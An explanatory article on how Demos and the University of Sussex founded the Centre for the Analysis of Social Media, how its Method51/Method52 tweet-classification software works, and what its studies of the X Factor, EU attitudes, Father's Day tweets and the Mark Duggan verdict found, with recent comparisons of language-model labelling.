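# The founding of Demos's Centre for the Analysis of Social Media with the University of Sussex

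## How Demos and Sussex came to set up the centre

The Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM) is a British research centre that studies society through what people post online. The London think tank Demos set it up around 2012 with the Text Analytics Group (TAG), a computer science laboratory at the University of Sussex. Demos supplied researchers who knew politics, extremism and public policy, and TAG supplied software that could sort very large numbers of short messages, mostly from Twitter (now X), faster than any team of readers could.

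### Demos and the Text Analytics Group

Martin Jacques, a former editor of *Marxism Today*, and Geoff Mulgan founded Demos in 1993. They believed that British voters were losing interest in politics and that political institutions were failing to adapt to social change. Demos is a charity and describes itself as independent of any party, although observers saw it as close to Tony Blair's Labour Party before the 1997 general election. Carl Miller, one of CASM's founders, presented the centre as a continuation of Demos's older work. In an article for Demos's journal, which P2P Foundation's *Centre for the Analysis of Social Media* reproduces in part, he recalled that Demos researchers had gone to hairdressers, built an urban beach and carried around a Domesday book to find out what people really thought. He thought Twitter now offered another source, in real time, alongside surveys and polls.

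TAG was much younger. David Weir and Jeremy Reffin started the laboratory in the summer of 2010, according to a statement by Weir that accompanies an article by two Edinburgh researchers, Llewellyn and Cram, in *Twitter Sentiment Analysis on the UK's EU Membership*. Weir, a professor of computer science at Sussex, took his first degree there in experimental psychology and moved into the formal study of grammar in 1983, according to the university's *What's on WhatsApp* (2020).

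The laboratory works on natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse written text. One of its basic tools is the classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Cooper describes how this works at CASM in *How politicians are learning from social media*. A researcher decides what the categories mean, then marks a small set of tweets, perhaps 100, by hand as positive or negative. The program uses those examples to estimate which label fits each of the remaining tweets, of which there may be millions.

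Opinions are harder to sort than this may suggest. Llewellyn and Cram discuss a tweet from the campaign before the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union. It reported that Sir John Major "is clear" that Britain "is stronger in Europe". A reader can see that the writer wanted Britain to remain. A general-purpose program would give the tweet a positive score, but the positive words describe Major and Britain, and the score doesn't connect them to a position on the referendum. A tweet calling Britain stronger outside Europe might well get the same score.

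### Too many posts to read

The founders started with the problem that social media produces more posts than people can read. *How CASM is exploring new tools for Twitter analysis*, published by *journalism.co.uk*, reported more than 1.5 million tweets from almost 280,000 people for one televised debate among party leaders in 2015, an average of 8,657 a minute. Reading one tweet every second without a break, a person would need more than 17 days to finish them.

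Volume also made it difficult to tell good information from bad. In *Twitter will change our response to everything*, written in the week of CASM's launch, Miller gave the example of the 2011 English riots. False stories about tigers in Primrose Hill and soldiers at Bank spread across Twitter, he wrote, while people missed real signs of the trouble to come.

Advertisers and marketing companies were already measuring social media, and Demos looked at their tools first. Alex Krasodomski-Jones, a Demos researcher, told Cooper that politicians who were shown such tools found them modern and attractive but could not use them, because they did not know how accurate the data were, whose views the data represented or how the technology worked. A minister who has to defend a policy has more reason to ask about these things than a company that wants to know whether people like its shoes.

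Miller made a similar complaint in the launch article. He said analysts took whatever sample was easiest to collect, so a loud minority, usually rich, urban and young, could drown out everyone else. They then reported raw totals with little regard for language, culture or context. He thought the industry had barely moved beyond a "counting game". Wallner (2013) reports in *The strengths and weaknesses of social media* that Jamie Bartlett, who ran the centre, also criticised journalists in a talk. He objected to news stories in which "Twitter users" respond with fury when the reporter has seen only a few angry tweets. Bartlett opened the talk by saying he did not like social media. He said think tanks had once looked five years ahead but technology had overtaken them, and he called CASM his "small and imperfect effort to bridge that gap".

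The fullest statement of what the founders wanted comes from Miller (2016), in *Putting data science in the service of social science*. He distinguished counting people from understanding them, and divided the centre's task into three layers:

- **Technology.** People who understood society but could not write code needed to be able to use the new tools themselves. CASM's answer was Method52, a program with a graphical interface in which researchers drag and drop components.
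- **Method.** The software had to fit into a research process that worried about the same things as other social science. Miller listed bias in how researchers collect data, the unrepresentative mix of people who use social media, the analyst's own preconceptions, the difficulty of measuring complex remarks in bulk, and the need to read results in the light of each platform's own customs.
- **Social science in charge.** Social scientists should choose the questions, draw the implications, decide how others use the research and set the ethical rules.

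Miller wrote this about four years after the launch, when the centre had a product to describe, and his account is probably tidier than the thinking in 2012. The method and ethics layers do have early support. The launch article promised research that would be reliable, ethical and useful. In *Walled gardens or gushing brooks?*, an August 2012 post for a network of social media researchers, Miller argued that people were settling questions of online privacy by metaphor. They pictured the internet as a set of public and private spaces, a flow of information or a library of texts, and each picture led to different conclusions about what a researcher might take. He wanted new concepts to replace all three. He did not mention software for non-programmers in what he wrote at the launch, and it seems to have become a central aim as the work with Sussex progressed.

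### The founders and their backgrounds

Bartlett was the centre's director and still had that title in a Little Atoms biography that lists his 2017 book *Radicals*. Miller was research director, and he is listed as founding research director in a later note under one of his articles. At Sussex, Weir and Reffin led the technical team. According to his profile on The Conversation, Simon Wibberley, a doctoral student whom Weir supervised, was a core member of CASM and lead developer of the software, which was earlier called Method51.

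Both Demos founders came to social media from the study of extremism and security. In spring 2012 Demos still described Bartlett as the head of its Violence and Extremism Programme. He had already used Facebook to survey people pollsters seldom reach. Wallner reports that he sent a survey to 100,000 online supporters of 15 extremist groups, on the left and the right, in twelve countries, and that 20,000 completed it. Bartlett was struck by how cheap this was. The survey had an obvious weakness, since the fifth who answered may have differed from the rest, but there was no membership list from which to draw a better sample.

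Miller had co-written two Demos publications, *The Power of Unreason* (2010), on conspiracy theories and extremism, and *Truth, Lies and the Internet* (2011). He and Bartlett also wrote a third, *#Intelligence* (2012), with Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It dealt with how the police and security agencies use social media. A biographical note on Miller from that period, in *Social media, national security and privacy*, describes his field as social media, the internet and security.

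This background shaped the choice of subjects. Miller said the new centre might produce evidence on radicalisation, public disorder, hate speech, political alienation and the effect of technology on people's sense of identity. The background also gave the two men a practical reason to want different methods. Surveys record what people choose to tell a researcher, while social media posts record what they say to each other, often within minutes of an event. But posts are not replies to a researcher's question, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what they are about.

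### The X Factor trial

One of the centre's first experiments tried to predict the weekly public vote on *The X Factor*, a televised singing contest on ITV. Miller called the programme "a perfect experiment" in an article in the Demos journal. Each week millions of people discussed which contestants they liked and who had performed well, and then voted, so researchers could check a prediction against the result within days.

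Miller (2012) describes the design in *Social Media Research for Policy Making (Knowledge Exchange Seminar)*, in the summary of a talk at the Oxford Internet Institute on 26 September 2012. The team borrowed the idea from the study of elections that people may vote out of long-standing loyalty or on their judgement of a recent performance. It called the loyalty "sediment" and the judgement "sentiment", and used both to score each contestant.

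| Part of the score | What it stood for | Data from Twitter | Data from other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sediment | Established loyalty to a contestant | Running total of positive comments | Facebook likes |
| Sentiment | Reaction to the latest performance | Positive tweets divided by positive plus negative tweets | YouTube likes per view |

The team then searched repeatedly for the weights that made the combined score fit best. It made 11 predictions, and nine were correct.

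Besides making predictions, the team built a live display of the audience's reaction while each contestant sang. The program collected tweets about the show, sorted them by contestant and used a natural language processing engine to mark each one as positive, negative or neutral. It divided the number of positive tweets by the number of negative ones, averaged the result over two seconds and plotted it on a moving graph.

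Nine out of 11 is a good score. If each prediction had been a coin toss, the team would have had about a 3 per cent chance of getting nine or more right, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the sample is small, and the method's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent. It is unclear from the summary whether the team fixed the weights before each result. A formula adjusted after the votes are known will fit those votes better than it predicts new ones. The summary also has no comparison with a simpler guide, such as the bookmakers' odds. The trial was a reasonable basis for further work, but it could not show that the same method would predict an election, where many voters never post about their choice.

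Whether Sussex took part is uncertain. The summary credits "CASM staff and experts" and names no university. TAG already existed, and the use of a natural language processing engine fits TAG's expertise, but this evidence is circumstantial. HuffPost UK's *Your X Factor Vote Could Predict Next General Election* describes XFactorTracker, a project by the Cambridge social scientist Noreena Hertz that also combined several platforms with natural language processing, apparently during the same series. The article mentions neither Demos nor Sussex, so XFactorTracker may have been the same project or only a similar one.

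Hertz reports that her system misjudged a contestant called Misha after a story about bullying, because nobody had entered "bully" in the program as a negative word. A classifier that learns from labelled tweets does not need someone to list every such word in advance, but it can only pick up a new meaning once a person has labelled fresh examples.

### 2011 or 2012

Miller said the series was the eighth, which ITV began broadcasting on 20 August 2011, according to *Infographic demonstrates the role of social media in The X Factor UK* (2011). If he was right, the trial came before the centre's public launch, which may help explain why accounts of the founding date conflict.

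*Carl Miller*, a biography on the website of RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, states that he co-founded CASM in 2011 and the company CASM Technology in 2014. Miller also gave 2011 in The SI Lab's interview *Intelligence People*, recalling that he and his colleagues set up the centre while they were watching the Arab Spring and the arguments over how much social media had mattered to the protests. However, his 2016 article and the New Statesman's *The Policy Ask with Carl Miller* both place the start in 2012. All four dates probably come from Miller, so the number of sources for each year is little help in deciding between them.

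Documents from the time give a better idea of when the centre launched. The note under Miller's *Making a # out of intelligence*, from May 2012, still described him as an associate of Demos, as did his post on privacy of 10 August. Two later articles describe him as CASM's research director. His article on the launch is undated, but it places the 2011 riots in the previous year and states that Demos launched the centre "this week". The other, *How can election campaigns tap the buzz?*, puts the launch in the previous week and refers to the upcoming police and crime commissioner elections of November 2012. Miller was presenting CASM's work in Oxford by 26 September, so the launch most likely took place in late August or September.

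Bartlett's account suggests a slightly earlier date. Wallner wrote in December 2013 that he had been running the centre for 18 months, which would mean it began in about June 2012. Most plausibly, the founders had the idea and ran the first experiments in 2011, and Demos organised the centre during 2012 and announced it in late summer or early autumn. On that reading, 2012 is the better founding date.

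It is less clear when Sussex formally joined. No Demos press release about the launch or written agreement with the university has come to light, though Demos's annual reports might contain more. Miller's two articles from the time of the launch mention computer scientists, described in one as academic, but don't name their university. The evidence that Sussex was a founding partner therefore comes from later statements, which agree with one another. In his 2016 article, Miller says the university's technologists were part of the centre from its establishment. The University of Sussex's *General election*, from 2015, states that its informatics experts set up CASM with Demos, and the university's 2020 article calls Weir a co-founder. The university's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, part of a later submission to the national assessment of university research, refers to a "long-standing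 collaboration" with the think tank, from which Weir and Reffin went on to set up CASM Technology.

The first firm evidence of joint work is an 18-month research project that Weir and Bartlett started on 1 April 2013, with Weir as principal investigator and Bartlett as co-investigator. *Towards a social media science*, on the website of the National Centre for Research Methods, describes the project. Its aims closely match the founders' complaints. They criticised existing methods for offering little more than raw counts from convenient samples, and proposed new ways to collect tweets, interpret them and protect the people who wrote them. They also promised to publish the software.

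## How the Method52 software sorts text

An early form of the software already existed when the research project with Demos was getting under way in 2013. Wibberley, Reffin and Weir had built it on DUALIST, an open-source program by Burr Settles, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. They described it, without giving it a name, in *Language Technology for Agile Social Media Science* (2013). Their *Method51 for Mining Insight from Social Media Datasets* (2014) presented a fuller version. With Method51, a researcher could collect tweets, train classifiers and link them on screen into a pipeline, a chain in which each classifier passes on only some of the texts it receives.

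Method52 is the later name of the Method51 platform, as Wibberley's profile indicates. Robertson's Sussex doctoral thesis, *Characterising semantically coherent classes of text through feature discovery* (2019), supports this by citing the 2014 paper on Method51 as the source for Method52. The thesis also traces the classifier trainer to DUALIST. The name must have changed by 2016, when Miller was writing about Method52, but the reason is unclear.

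The developers released Method51 under an open-source licence and put the code on GitHub, a software-sharing site. The code for the later Method52 may not be public. The University of Sussex describes Method52 as a platform that its researchers co-develop and that is also used commercially.

### From search to pipeline

*Optimising Agile Social Media Analysis* (Kober and Weir, 2015) explains the process using the example of a political scientist who wants to know how Twitter reacted to a speech by David Cameron, then prime minister. She first searches Twitter for "Cameron", which also brings in tweets about the actress Cameron Diaz. Analysts keep the search broad because a narrow one would miss parts of the conversation. They can never be sure how much they have missed, since they don't know how many relevant tweets exist.

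One tweet in an analyst's collection might read "Cameron dodged the tax question again" (an invented example). Her first classifier separates tweets about the prime minister from the rest and keeps this one. While labelling tweets, she has noticed that people are discussing Cameron's personality, tax policy and the referendum on Europe, so she trains a second classifier to sort tweets into those three groups. It puts this tweet under tax policy, where another classifier, trained only for that group, marks it as negative. The software then adds the tweet to a count, which it can plot over time.

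Before training each classifier, an analyst labels a random sample of tweets and sets it aside as a gold standard for testing the classifier later. Several people can share the labelling, and the software shows how often they agree and which tweets they label differently. Some disagreements arise because nobody has decided what a category means. In one example from 2013, a tweet linked to an opinion article without comment, and the team had to decide whether sharing the article counted as expressing an attitude.

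The classifiers can also improve the original search. The software lists words that are common in relevant tweets and rare in irrelevant ones as candidates for new search terms. But a word that works well inside the collection may return many irrelevant tweets when used alone, so the analyst searches for it by itself and runs the results through the relevance classifier to see how many it marks as relevant. Robertson later developed a way to adjust the search automatically as people's vocabulary changes.

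In a long pipeline, mistakes made by earlier classifiers carry through to later ones. If three classifiers in a row each kept 80 per cent of the relevant tweets they received, and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 51 per cent of the relevant tweets would reach the end.

### How a classifier learns in minutes

Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, explains the method inside DUALIST. It uses Naive Bayes, a simple formula that treats a tweet as a collection of separate words:

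P(class | tweet) = P(class) × P(word 1 | class) × P(word 2 | class) × … ÷ Z

P(class) is how common the category is overall. Each P(word | class) is how often that word appears in tweets of that category. Z makes the probabilities of all the categories add up to 1. The program calculates the probability of each category and chooses the most probable one.

During training, the program counts how often each word occurs in the labelled tweets for each category. It adds one to every count, so that a word absent from those tweets does not get a probability of zero, and then divides each count by the category's total to get the word's probability.

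Analysts can label words as well as tweets. If an analyst marks "gift" as typical of people asking for present ideas, DUALIST adds 50 imaginary occurrences of "gift" to that category, so labelling one word can have as much effect as labelling many tweets. Settles tried many values for this number and found that accuracy changed little below 100. Labelling words was also quicker in his tests, taking people 3.2 seconds on average, compared with 10.8 seconds for a document.

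The program also selects what the analyst should label next, a technique called active learning. It ranks tweets by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the categories are equally likely. With two categories, a tweet with a 0.5 probability of belonging to one of them comes before a tweet with a 0.95 probability. The program ranks words by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a tweet contains the word reduces uncertainty about the tweet's category. It lists the most informative words in a column under each category, and the analyst can type in others.

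Wibberley and his co-authors saw a second benefit in this. The analyst sees the hardest borderline cases early and quickly finds out whether the categories make sense. But these tweets are chosen for being unusual and would make a misleading test, so the gold standard has to come from a random sample.

Most tweets never get a label from a person, but the program still learns from them through a procedure called expectation-maximisation. It has two steps:

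1. The program builds a rough classifier from the labelled words alone and uses it to estimate the category of every unlabelled tweet.
2. It counts all the words again, using both the labelled tweets and its own estimates. Each estimated tweet has only a tenth of the weight of a labelled one.

If "gift" often appears alongside "stuck" in the unlabelled tweets, "stuck" starts to count as a sign of a request, even though nobody has labelled it. The two steps can be repeated until the results stop changing, but Settles ran only one round because more took time and rarely helped.

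Because retraining involves only counting and multiplication, it usually took a fraction of a second on his smaller collections. A researcher could label a few items, press a button and get a new set of questions almost immediately, without writing code or choosing technical settings.

Settles had five members of his own research group use the program to sort university web pages, newsgroup messages and film reviews, spending six minutes on each task. Labelling both words and documents worked better than labelling documents alone in 13 of 15 trials, and often reached about 90 per cent of the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the available labels. But these users were researchers in the field, and none of the texts were tweets. In a separate trial, one person spent 20 minutes training a classifier to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The classifier was right about 66 per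 cent of the time, while the people checking it agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time.

### What the formula gets wrong

An invented example shows how the formula works and where it fails. Suppose 4 per cent of tweets about Father's Day are requests for gift ideas. Suppose "gift" is 4 times as likely to appear in a request as in any other tweet, and "ideas" 10 times as likely. A new tweet contains both words, and its other words make neither category more likely.

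Before the program looks at the words, the odds of a request are 4 to 96. It multiplies them by 4 for "gift" and by 10 for "ideas":

(4 ÷ 96) × 4 × 10 ≈ 1.67

Odds of 1.67 to 1 are a probability of 1.67 ÷ 2.67, or 0.625. The program labels the tweet a request.

The multiplication is valid only if, within each category, the two words appear independently of each other. This "naive" assumption is often false, because words in common phrases such as "gift ideas" tend to appear together. If "ideas" never appeared without "gift", seeing "gift" as well would add no information, and the odds should rise only tenfold, to about 0.42. The true probability would then be 0.29, so the tweet would probably not be a request.

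Naive Bayes can be overconfident because it counts related words as separate evidence. In active learning, a tweet misclassified with high confidence is less likely to reach the analyst. The formula also ignores word order, so "Cameron beat Miliband" and "Miliband beat Cameron" get the same score.

### Testing against the gold standard

The share of correct labels can be a poor test when a category is rare. If 4 per cent of tweets are requests, a program that never finds one is still right 96 per cent of the time. Method51 therefore also reports scores based on two other measures:

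- **Precision** is the share of flagged tweets that are right.
- **Recall** is the share of the tweets it should have flagged that the program did flag.

Take a gold standard of 1,000 tweets that contains 40 requests. A classifier flags 50 tweets, and 30 of them are requests. Its precision is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, and its recall is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

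Here F1 is about 0.67. Because F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, a classifier can't get a high score by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious cases.

A gold standard has limits. A random sample of 200 tweets would contain only about eight requests, so one or two mistakes could change the score substantially. The score also measures agreement with the people who labelled the sample, who may have disagreed among themselves.

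### Improving the classifier

By 2015 social scientists had used the system on enough subjects for Kober and Weir to test its settings. They took 24 collections of tweets from real projects, on subjects such as party leaders' debates, floods and misogyny, and added two standard research collections. They looked for changes that would make the classifier more accurate.

The imaginary occurrences, one for every word, could outweigh the real counts. In one collection about Cameron, analysts had labelled only 205 tweets, but the whole collection contained more than 33,000 different words. Kober and Weir replaced the 1 with a smaller number based on the size of the vocabulary and the amount of labelled text, which comes to 0.1 for a collection like this. In a test without unlabelled tweets, the change improved results on 18 of the 26 collections and raised F1 by 2.5 per cent on average.

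The unlabelled tweets caused a similar problem. The Cameron collection had about 33,600 of them, so even at a tenth of the normal weight they counted for 16 times as much as the labelled ones. Kober and Weir reduced the weight until the two groups counted equally. They also tried two other ways of learning from unlabelled tweets and a version of Naive Bayes that records only whether a word appears. On all but two collections, at least one of the new combinations beat the original settings. For the Cameron collection, the best combination raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.83.

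No single method scored best on every collection. A classifier that ignored the unlabelled tweets came top on six, so the extra data did not always help. Counting pairs and triples of words, an obvious remedy for the false assumption that words are independent, did not always help either. On one collection about floods, adding triples raised one method's score by almost 10 per cent and lowered another's by nearly as much. Kober and Weir suspected that hashtags were part of the reason, since a hashtag like "#CameronMustGo" already expresses a whole opinion in what the program treats as one word.

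These results apply only to part of the system. To isolate the effect of the formula, Kober and Weir left out active learning and the labelling of words, which they thought might be the main reason people could train classifiers so quickly. Robertson found problems with these features too. Analysts could struggle to interpret single words, the program's suggestions were not always useful, and understanding the data well enough to train a good classifier still took time.

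### Method52 and large language models

The University of Sussex has continued to use Method52. It describes pipelines that collect posts from several social media sites, estimate where they came from, remove those that are not hateful and sort the rest by target and type of hate. Its researchers also use the platform to track disinformation and to build a collection of mainly Arabic tweets about sexism and discrimination. Another project, begun in 2018, adapted the pipeline to records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from about 1750 to 1820.

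Researchers can now use a large language model to label tweets from written instructions, without any training examples. This option did not exist when Sussex built the software. Recent studies compare such models with small classifiers trained on labelled text. Most of these classifiers are more advanced than Naive Bayes because they are neural networks that have already learned general patterns of language. The studies do not measure how Method52 itself would perform.

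Language models are not always more accurate than small classifiers. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks. On 9 of the 17 tasks where they could compare the two, a small classifier trained in 2023 scored higher than the best language model. Some differences were very large. On a 100-point version of F1, the best language model scored 76 for identifying a writer's stance, compared with 36 for the small classifier, but only 31 for empathy, compared with 72. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) also reports mixed results, with GPT-5.2 doing best at judging sociability but comparatively poorly at judging competence.

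Cost matters too when a collection contains millions of tweets. At the prices Ibrahim and Zaki paid, labelling a million short texts would cost from about $40 with the cheapest language model to $7,900 with the most expensive. Many researchers therefore use a language model instead of an analyst to label some of the texts, and then train a small classifier on those labels.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from GPT-5.2 with labels from people on German TikTok comments about immigration. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. Classifiers trained on the GPT-5.2 labels were better at detecting hostility to immigrants, but only when the model was asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then, separately, whether it was hostile. Method52 pipelines often divide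 the task similarly, sorting by relevance and then by attitude.

In the same study, active learning gave no reliable advantage over choosing comments at random. But a language model had already removed comments on other subjects, and about a fifth of the remaining comments were hostile. Active learning may be more useful when the category is much rarer, as gift requests are.

Human labels can still be better than the same number of labels from a language model. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels scored about 3 points higher than those trained on 1,497 of the model's labels. Using all 11,451 of the model's labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points at a cost of less than 70 cents, which would be a good trade-off for many projects.

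People are harder to replace in testing. Hakimi and colleagues still needed 1,200 comments labelled by people to find out which classifiers worked. Without such a check, a model's confident mistakes can go unnoticed. Ibrahim and Zaki tested a cheap model that gives each label a confidence score, and found that passing its uncertain cases to a language model could match the language model's accuracy at a quarter to half of the cost. But on the empathy task, the cheap model was at least 90 per cent confident about 78 per cent of the texts, and only 38 per cent of those labels were right.

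## How machine-sorted tweets became social research

Analysts could train a classifier in minutes, but the Sussex team had to learn by trial and error which classifiers to train. Wibberley and colleagues describe three of the team's studies in the 2014 paper on Method51. The team began the first study with a fixed plan, which worked badly. In the later studies, they drew the categories from the tweets.

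### Attitudes to the European Union

The first study examined what EU citizens thought during the eurozone crisis of 2013. The team chose six topics, including the euro and José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, and collected tweets on each in English, French and German, producing 18 streams of tweets.

Every stream had its own classifiers, but always in the same three layers. The first kept the relevant tweets, the second kept those that expressed an attitude, and the third sorted the attitudes by sentiment. Measured against labels from people, the classifiers' F1 scores varied enormously from stream to stream:

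| Layer | Number of categories | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Attitude | 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A score of 0.1 is very poor. Random guessing among three equally common categories would score about 0.33, although it would score much lower on a rare category, and strong opinions may well have been rare. When Pew Research Center (2014) studied tweets about the candidates for Barroso's job, between 65 and 79 per cent were neither clearly positive nor clearly negative.

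The streams needed different treatment. A search for "#euro" also returned tweets about sports competitions, so that stream needed a relevance classifier. Tweets that mentioned Barroso didn't need filtering because nearly all of them were about him.

Sentiment was a harder problem. People mostly expressed attitudes when an event provoked them, in bursts of a few hours to a few days that the team called Twitcidents. One followed a speech in which David Cameron was sceptical of the EU. Many people praised the speech, and their praise was evidence of hostility to the EU. A program that simply added up positive and negative tweets would have counted that praise as support for the EU.

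The team concluded that analysts should study each Twitcident separately and work out what a positive or negative reaction means in that case. This makes the results more accurate but harder to compare. If the categories change with each event, a researcher can't draw a single line showing how attitudes to the EU changed over the year.

### *Vox Digitas*

Demos published the full study as *Vox Digitas* in August 2014. Bartlett, Miller, Weir, Reffin and Wibberley wrote it, according to Experientia's *How EU leaders can listen to the views of their citizens*. *Vox Digitas* noted that close to 350 million people in Europe used social networks, and that more of these people logged in every day than had voted in the last European elections. It argued that listening to them could help close the "democratic deficit", the distance between EU institutions and the people they govern. It also discussed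 how trustworthy the method was and whether the public would accept it.

One of its clearer results was that tweets mentioning Barroso rose to more than ten times their average during a summit on 14 March 2013, according to Miller's article, which P2P Foundation reproduces. The low scores do little to undermine this finding, because counting mentions does not require a sentiment classifier. They matter much more for claims about what people thought of Barroso. The comparison with voters is also weaker than it sounds, because people who log in to a social network do not necessarily post about the EU.

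Miller says the project used 63 trained algorithms, while the 2014 paper describes 18 streams. The figures measure different things because each stream passed through several classifiers. Three layers of classifiers per stream would account for 54 of the algorithms, leaving nine. The team may have trained those nine for particular events or to replace classifiers that had failed, but this is a guess.

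### Letting the tweets suggest the categories

After the EU study, the team adopted an approach it called Patterns of Use analysis. An analyst reads the tweets, tries out a few quick classifiers and drops the ones that don't work before settling on a pipeline. The idea comes from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed in the 1960s. Researchers using grounded theory build their categories from the material they collect.

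One risk of this approach is that two analysts might notice different patterns in the same tweets, a difference that an F1 score would not measure. The paper calls for an "unbiased examination" of the data, but it reports no test of whether separate analysts would create similar categories.

The team developed the approach further in a commercial exercise to find people who would welcome an advertisement for Father's Day gifts. The analysts expected to find advertisements, general chat and some people wondering what to buy. The most common kind of tweet tended to obscure the others, so they built a classifier to remove it, looked at what remained and repeated the process. They named this the Russian Doll approach.

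Removing the advertisements revealed an unexpected group of people who were sad or angry about an absent father, often because of a death or a family breakdown. They wrote about 10 per cent of all the tweets. Marketing made up 50 per cent, miscellaneous comments 36 per cent and requests for gift ideas only 4 per cent. A simple sentiment classifier might have marked the distressed tweets as negative, but it would not have shown why advertisers should leave the people who wrote them alone.

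The final pipeline's first two layers removed marketing, the third judged whether a tweet's writer was a suitable target, and the fourth looked for explicit requests. Wibberley and his co-authors called the pipeline's performance good, which is fair for the first layer, where both categories scored above 0.84. The third layer scored only 0.227 on marketing, but this may not matter much, since the earlier layers had already removed most of the advertisements and probably left the ones that looked like ordinary tweets.

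The two most important groups had more worrying scores, 0.583 for gift requests and 0.564 for distressed tweets. If precision and recall were equal for distressed tweets, the classifier would miss about 44% of them. An advertiser who contacted only people making explicit requests would still avoid most of the people who wrote them. One who contacted everybody the third layer marked as suitable could send gift ideas to many grieving people.

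### The Mark Duggan verdict

On 4 August 2011 a police officer in north London shot and killed Mark Duggan, a young black man. Riots followed in London and other English cities. On 8 January 2014 an inquest jury decided by eight to two that the killing was lawful, although it found that Duggan had no gun in his hand when the officer fired. The team had been collecting tweets about the case for about a month and treated the reaction to the verdict as a separate Twitcident.

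The analysts sorted the reactions into four categories. Miller, in *This is your brain online*, gave the number of tweets for three of them:

| Category | Typical content | F1 | Share in the 2014 paper | Tweets reported by Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Justice | Duggan was unarmed, or the police are racist | 0.842 | 17% | about 28,000 |
| Justice | Duggan had a gun, or "had it coming" | 0.636 | 58% | 8,300 |
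| Riot | Warnings of riots or calls for calm | 0.737 | 7% | 3,500 |
| Watching | Neutral interest in the case | 0.451 | 18% | not given |

The paper and the article differ on which side was larger. Miller wrote that the 28,000 tweets rejecting the verdict were 58 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 48,000. The 8,300 tweets defending it would then be 17 per cent. The paper has these two percentages reversed, probably by mistake. The F1 scores may be reversed too, but if they are correct, the larger category has the higher score, as is often the case. Miller also wrote that 53,000 tweets expressed an attitude, about 5,000 more than his percentages imply.

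The paper again described the performance as good. That seems right for "No Justice", if the score belongs to it, but not for "Watching", which had an F1 of 0.451. The 18 per cent share for "Watching" is therefore a rough estimate at best.

Miller was more cautious, calling the technology "probably, overall, about 70% accurate". His main result could hold despite errors on that scale. The two sides would be equal in size only if about 9,850 of the 28,000 tweets counted as rejecting the verdict, more than a third, actually defended it, and no tweets had been misclassified the other way. Critical tweets therefore probably outnumbered supportive ones, but their share may not have been exactly 58 per cent.

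People first expressed anger, then a short burst of fear about riots, and only later began to defend the jury and the police. A daily total would have hidden this sequence.

### How errors change a percentage

A classifier that makes many mistakes can still report a share close to the true one. In an invented collection of 10,000 tweets, 400, or 4 per cent, are requests for gift ideas. A classifier with a recall of 0.6 finds 240 of them. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,600 tweets, which adds 192. It therefore flags 432 tweets in total and reports a share of 4.3 per cent.

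That is very close to the true figure because the 160 requests the classifier missed nearly cancel out the 192 tweets it wrongly included. But only 240 of the 432 tweets it flagged, or 56 per cent, are requests. Its F1 score is 0.58, about the same as that of the real Father's Day classifier. This is accurate enough for a researcher who wants only the overall share, but an advertiser using the flagged tweets would contact the wrong person almost half the time.

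The errors would not cancel out if the true share changed. If requests doubled to 8 per cent the next day, the classifier would find 480 of the 800 requests and wrongly flag 184 other tweets. The reported share would be 6.6 per cent, a rise of about 54 per cent when the true rise was 100 per cent.

A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

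On the first day this gives (0.0432 − 0.02) ÷ (0.6 − 0.02), which is 0.04. But the error rates are estimated from a gold standard, and the estimates are imprecise when it is small. With 1,000 labelled tweets, the false-positive rate in this example could plausibly be between 1.1 and 2.9 per cent. The corrected share would then range from about 2.5 to 5.5 per cent, even if the recall were known exactly. The rates can also change whenever people start talking about something new, so each Twitcident needs its own gold standard.

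Wibberley and his co-authors recognised part of this problem. They wrote that F1 scores give only indirect evidence of how a classifier sorts the unlabelled tweets, and wanted Method51 to show this more directly. They also advised analysts to consider the question, the data and the technology together, and to change the question if the tweets do not contain an answer that the software can detect.

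### Who was on Twitter

Even a perfect classifier can only sort the tweets that the search terms collect. NCRM lists constantly updating those terms among the aims of Weir and Bartlett's 2013 project. This could bring in more of the relevant tweets, but not the opinions of people who never tweeted.

CASM took up that problem with the polling company Ipsos MORI in *The Road to Representivity*, published in September 2015. As Demos' *The Representivity Puzzle* (2015) explains, the researchers compared the issues and brands people mentioned most on Twitter with those they mentioned most in face-to-face surveys. They also compared how Twitter users talked about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the Labour leader, with the two men's offline favourability ratings. They found that Twitter's users were demographically unlike the population, that very active users had too much influence on the results,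 and that some accounts were bots.

Outside research supports the first of these findings. Blank (2016), in *The Digital Divide among Twitter Users and its Implications for Social Research*, found that British Twitter users were younger, wealthier and better educated than other internet users, who differed from people offline in the same ways. Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* reports British Election Study figures showing that Twitter users preferred Labour to the Conservatives by 37 per cent to 31 at the 2015 general election. Everybody else preferred the Conservatives by 38 to 31, so even an accurate count of Twitter users' votes would have given the wrong winner.

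The paper's remedies included filtering out irrelevant posts, separating bots from people and institutions from individuals, and limiting the effect of prolific users. The 2015 leaders' debate produced more than five tweets per person on average, but a researcher can fairly easily limit the effect of prolific users by counting each account once.

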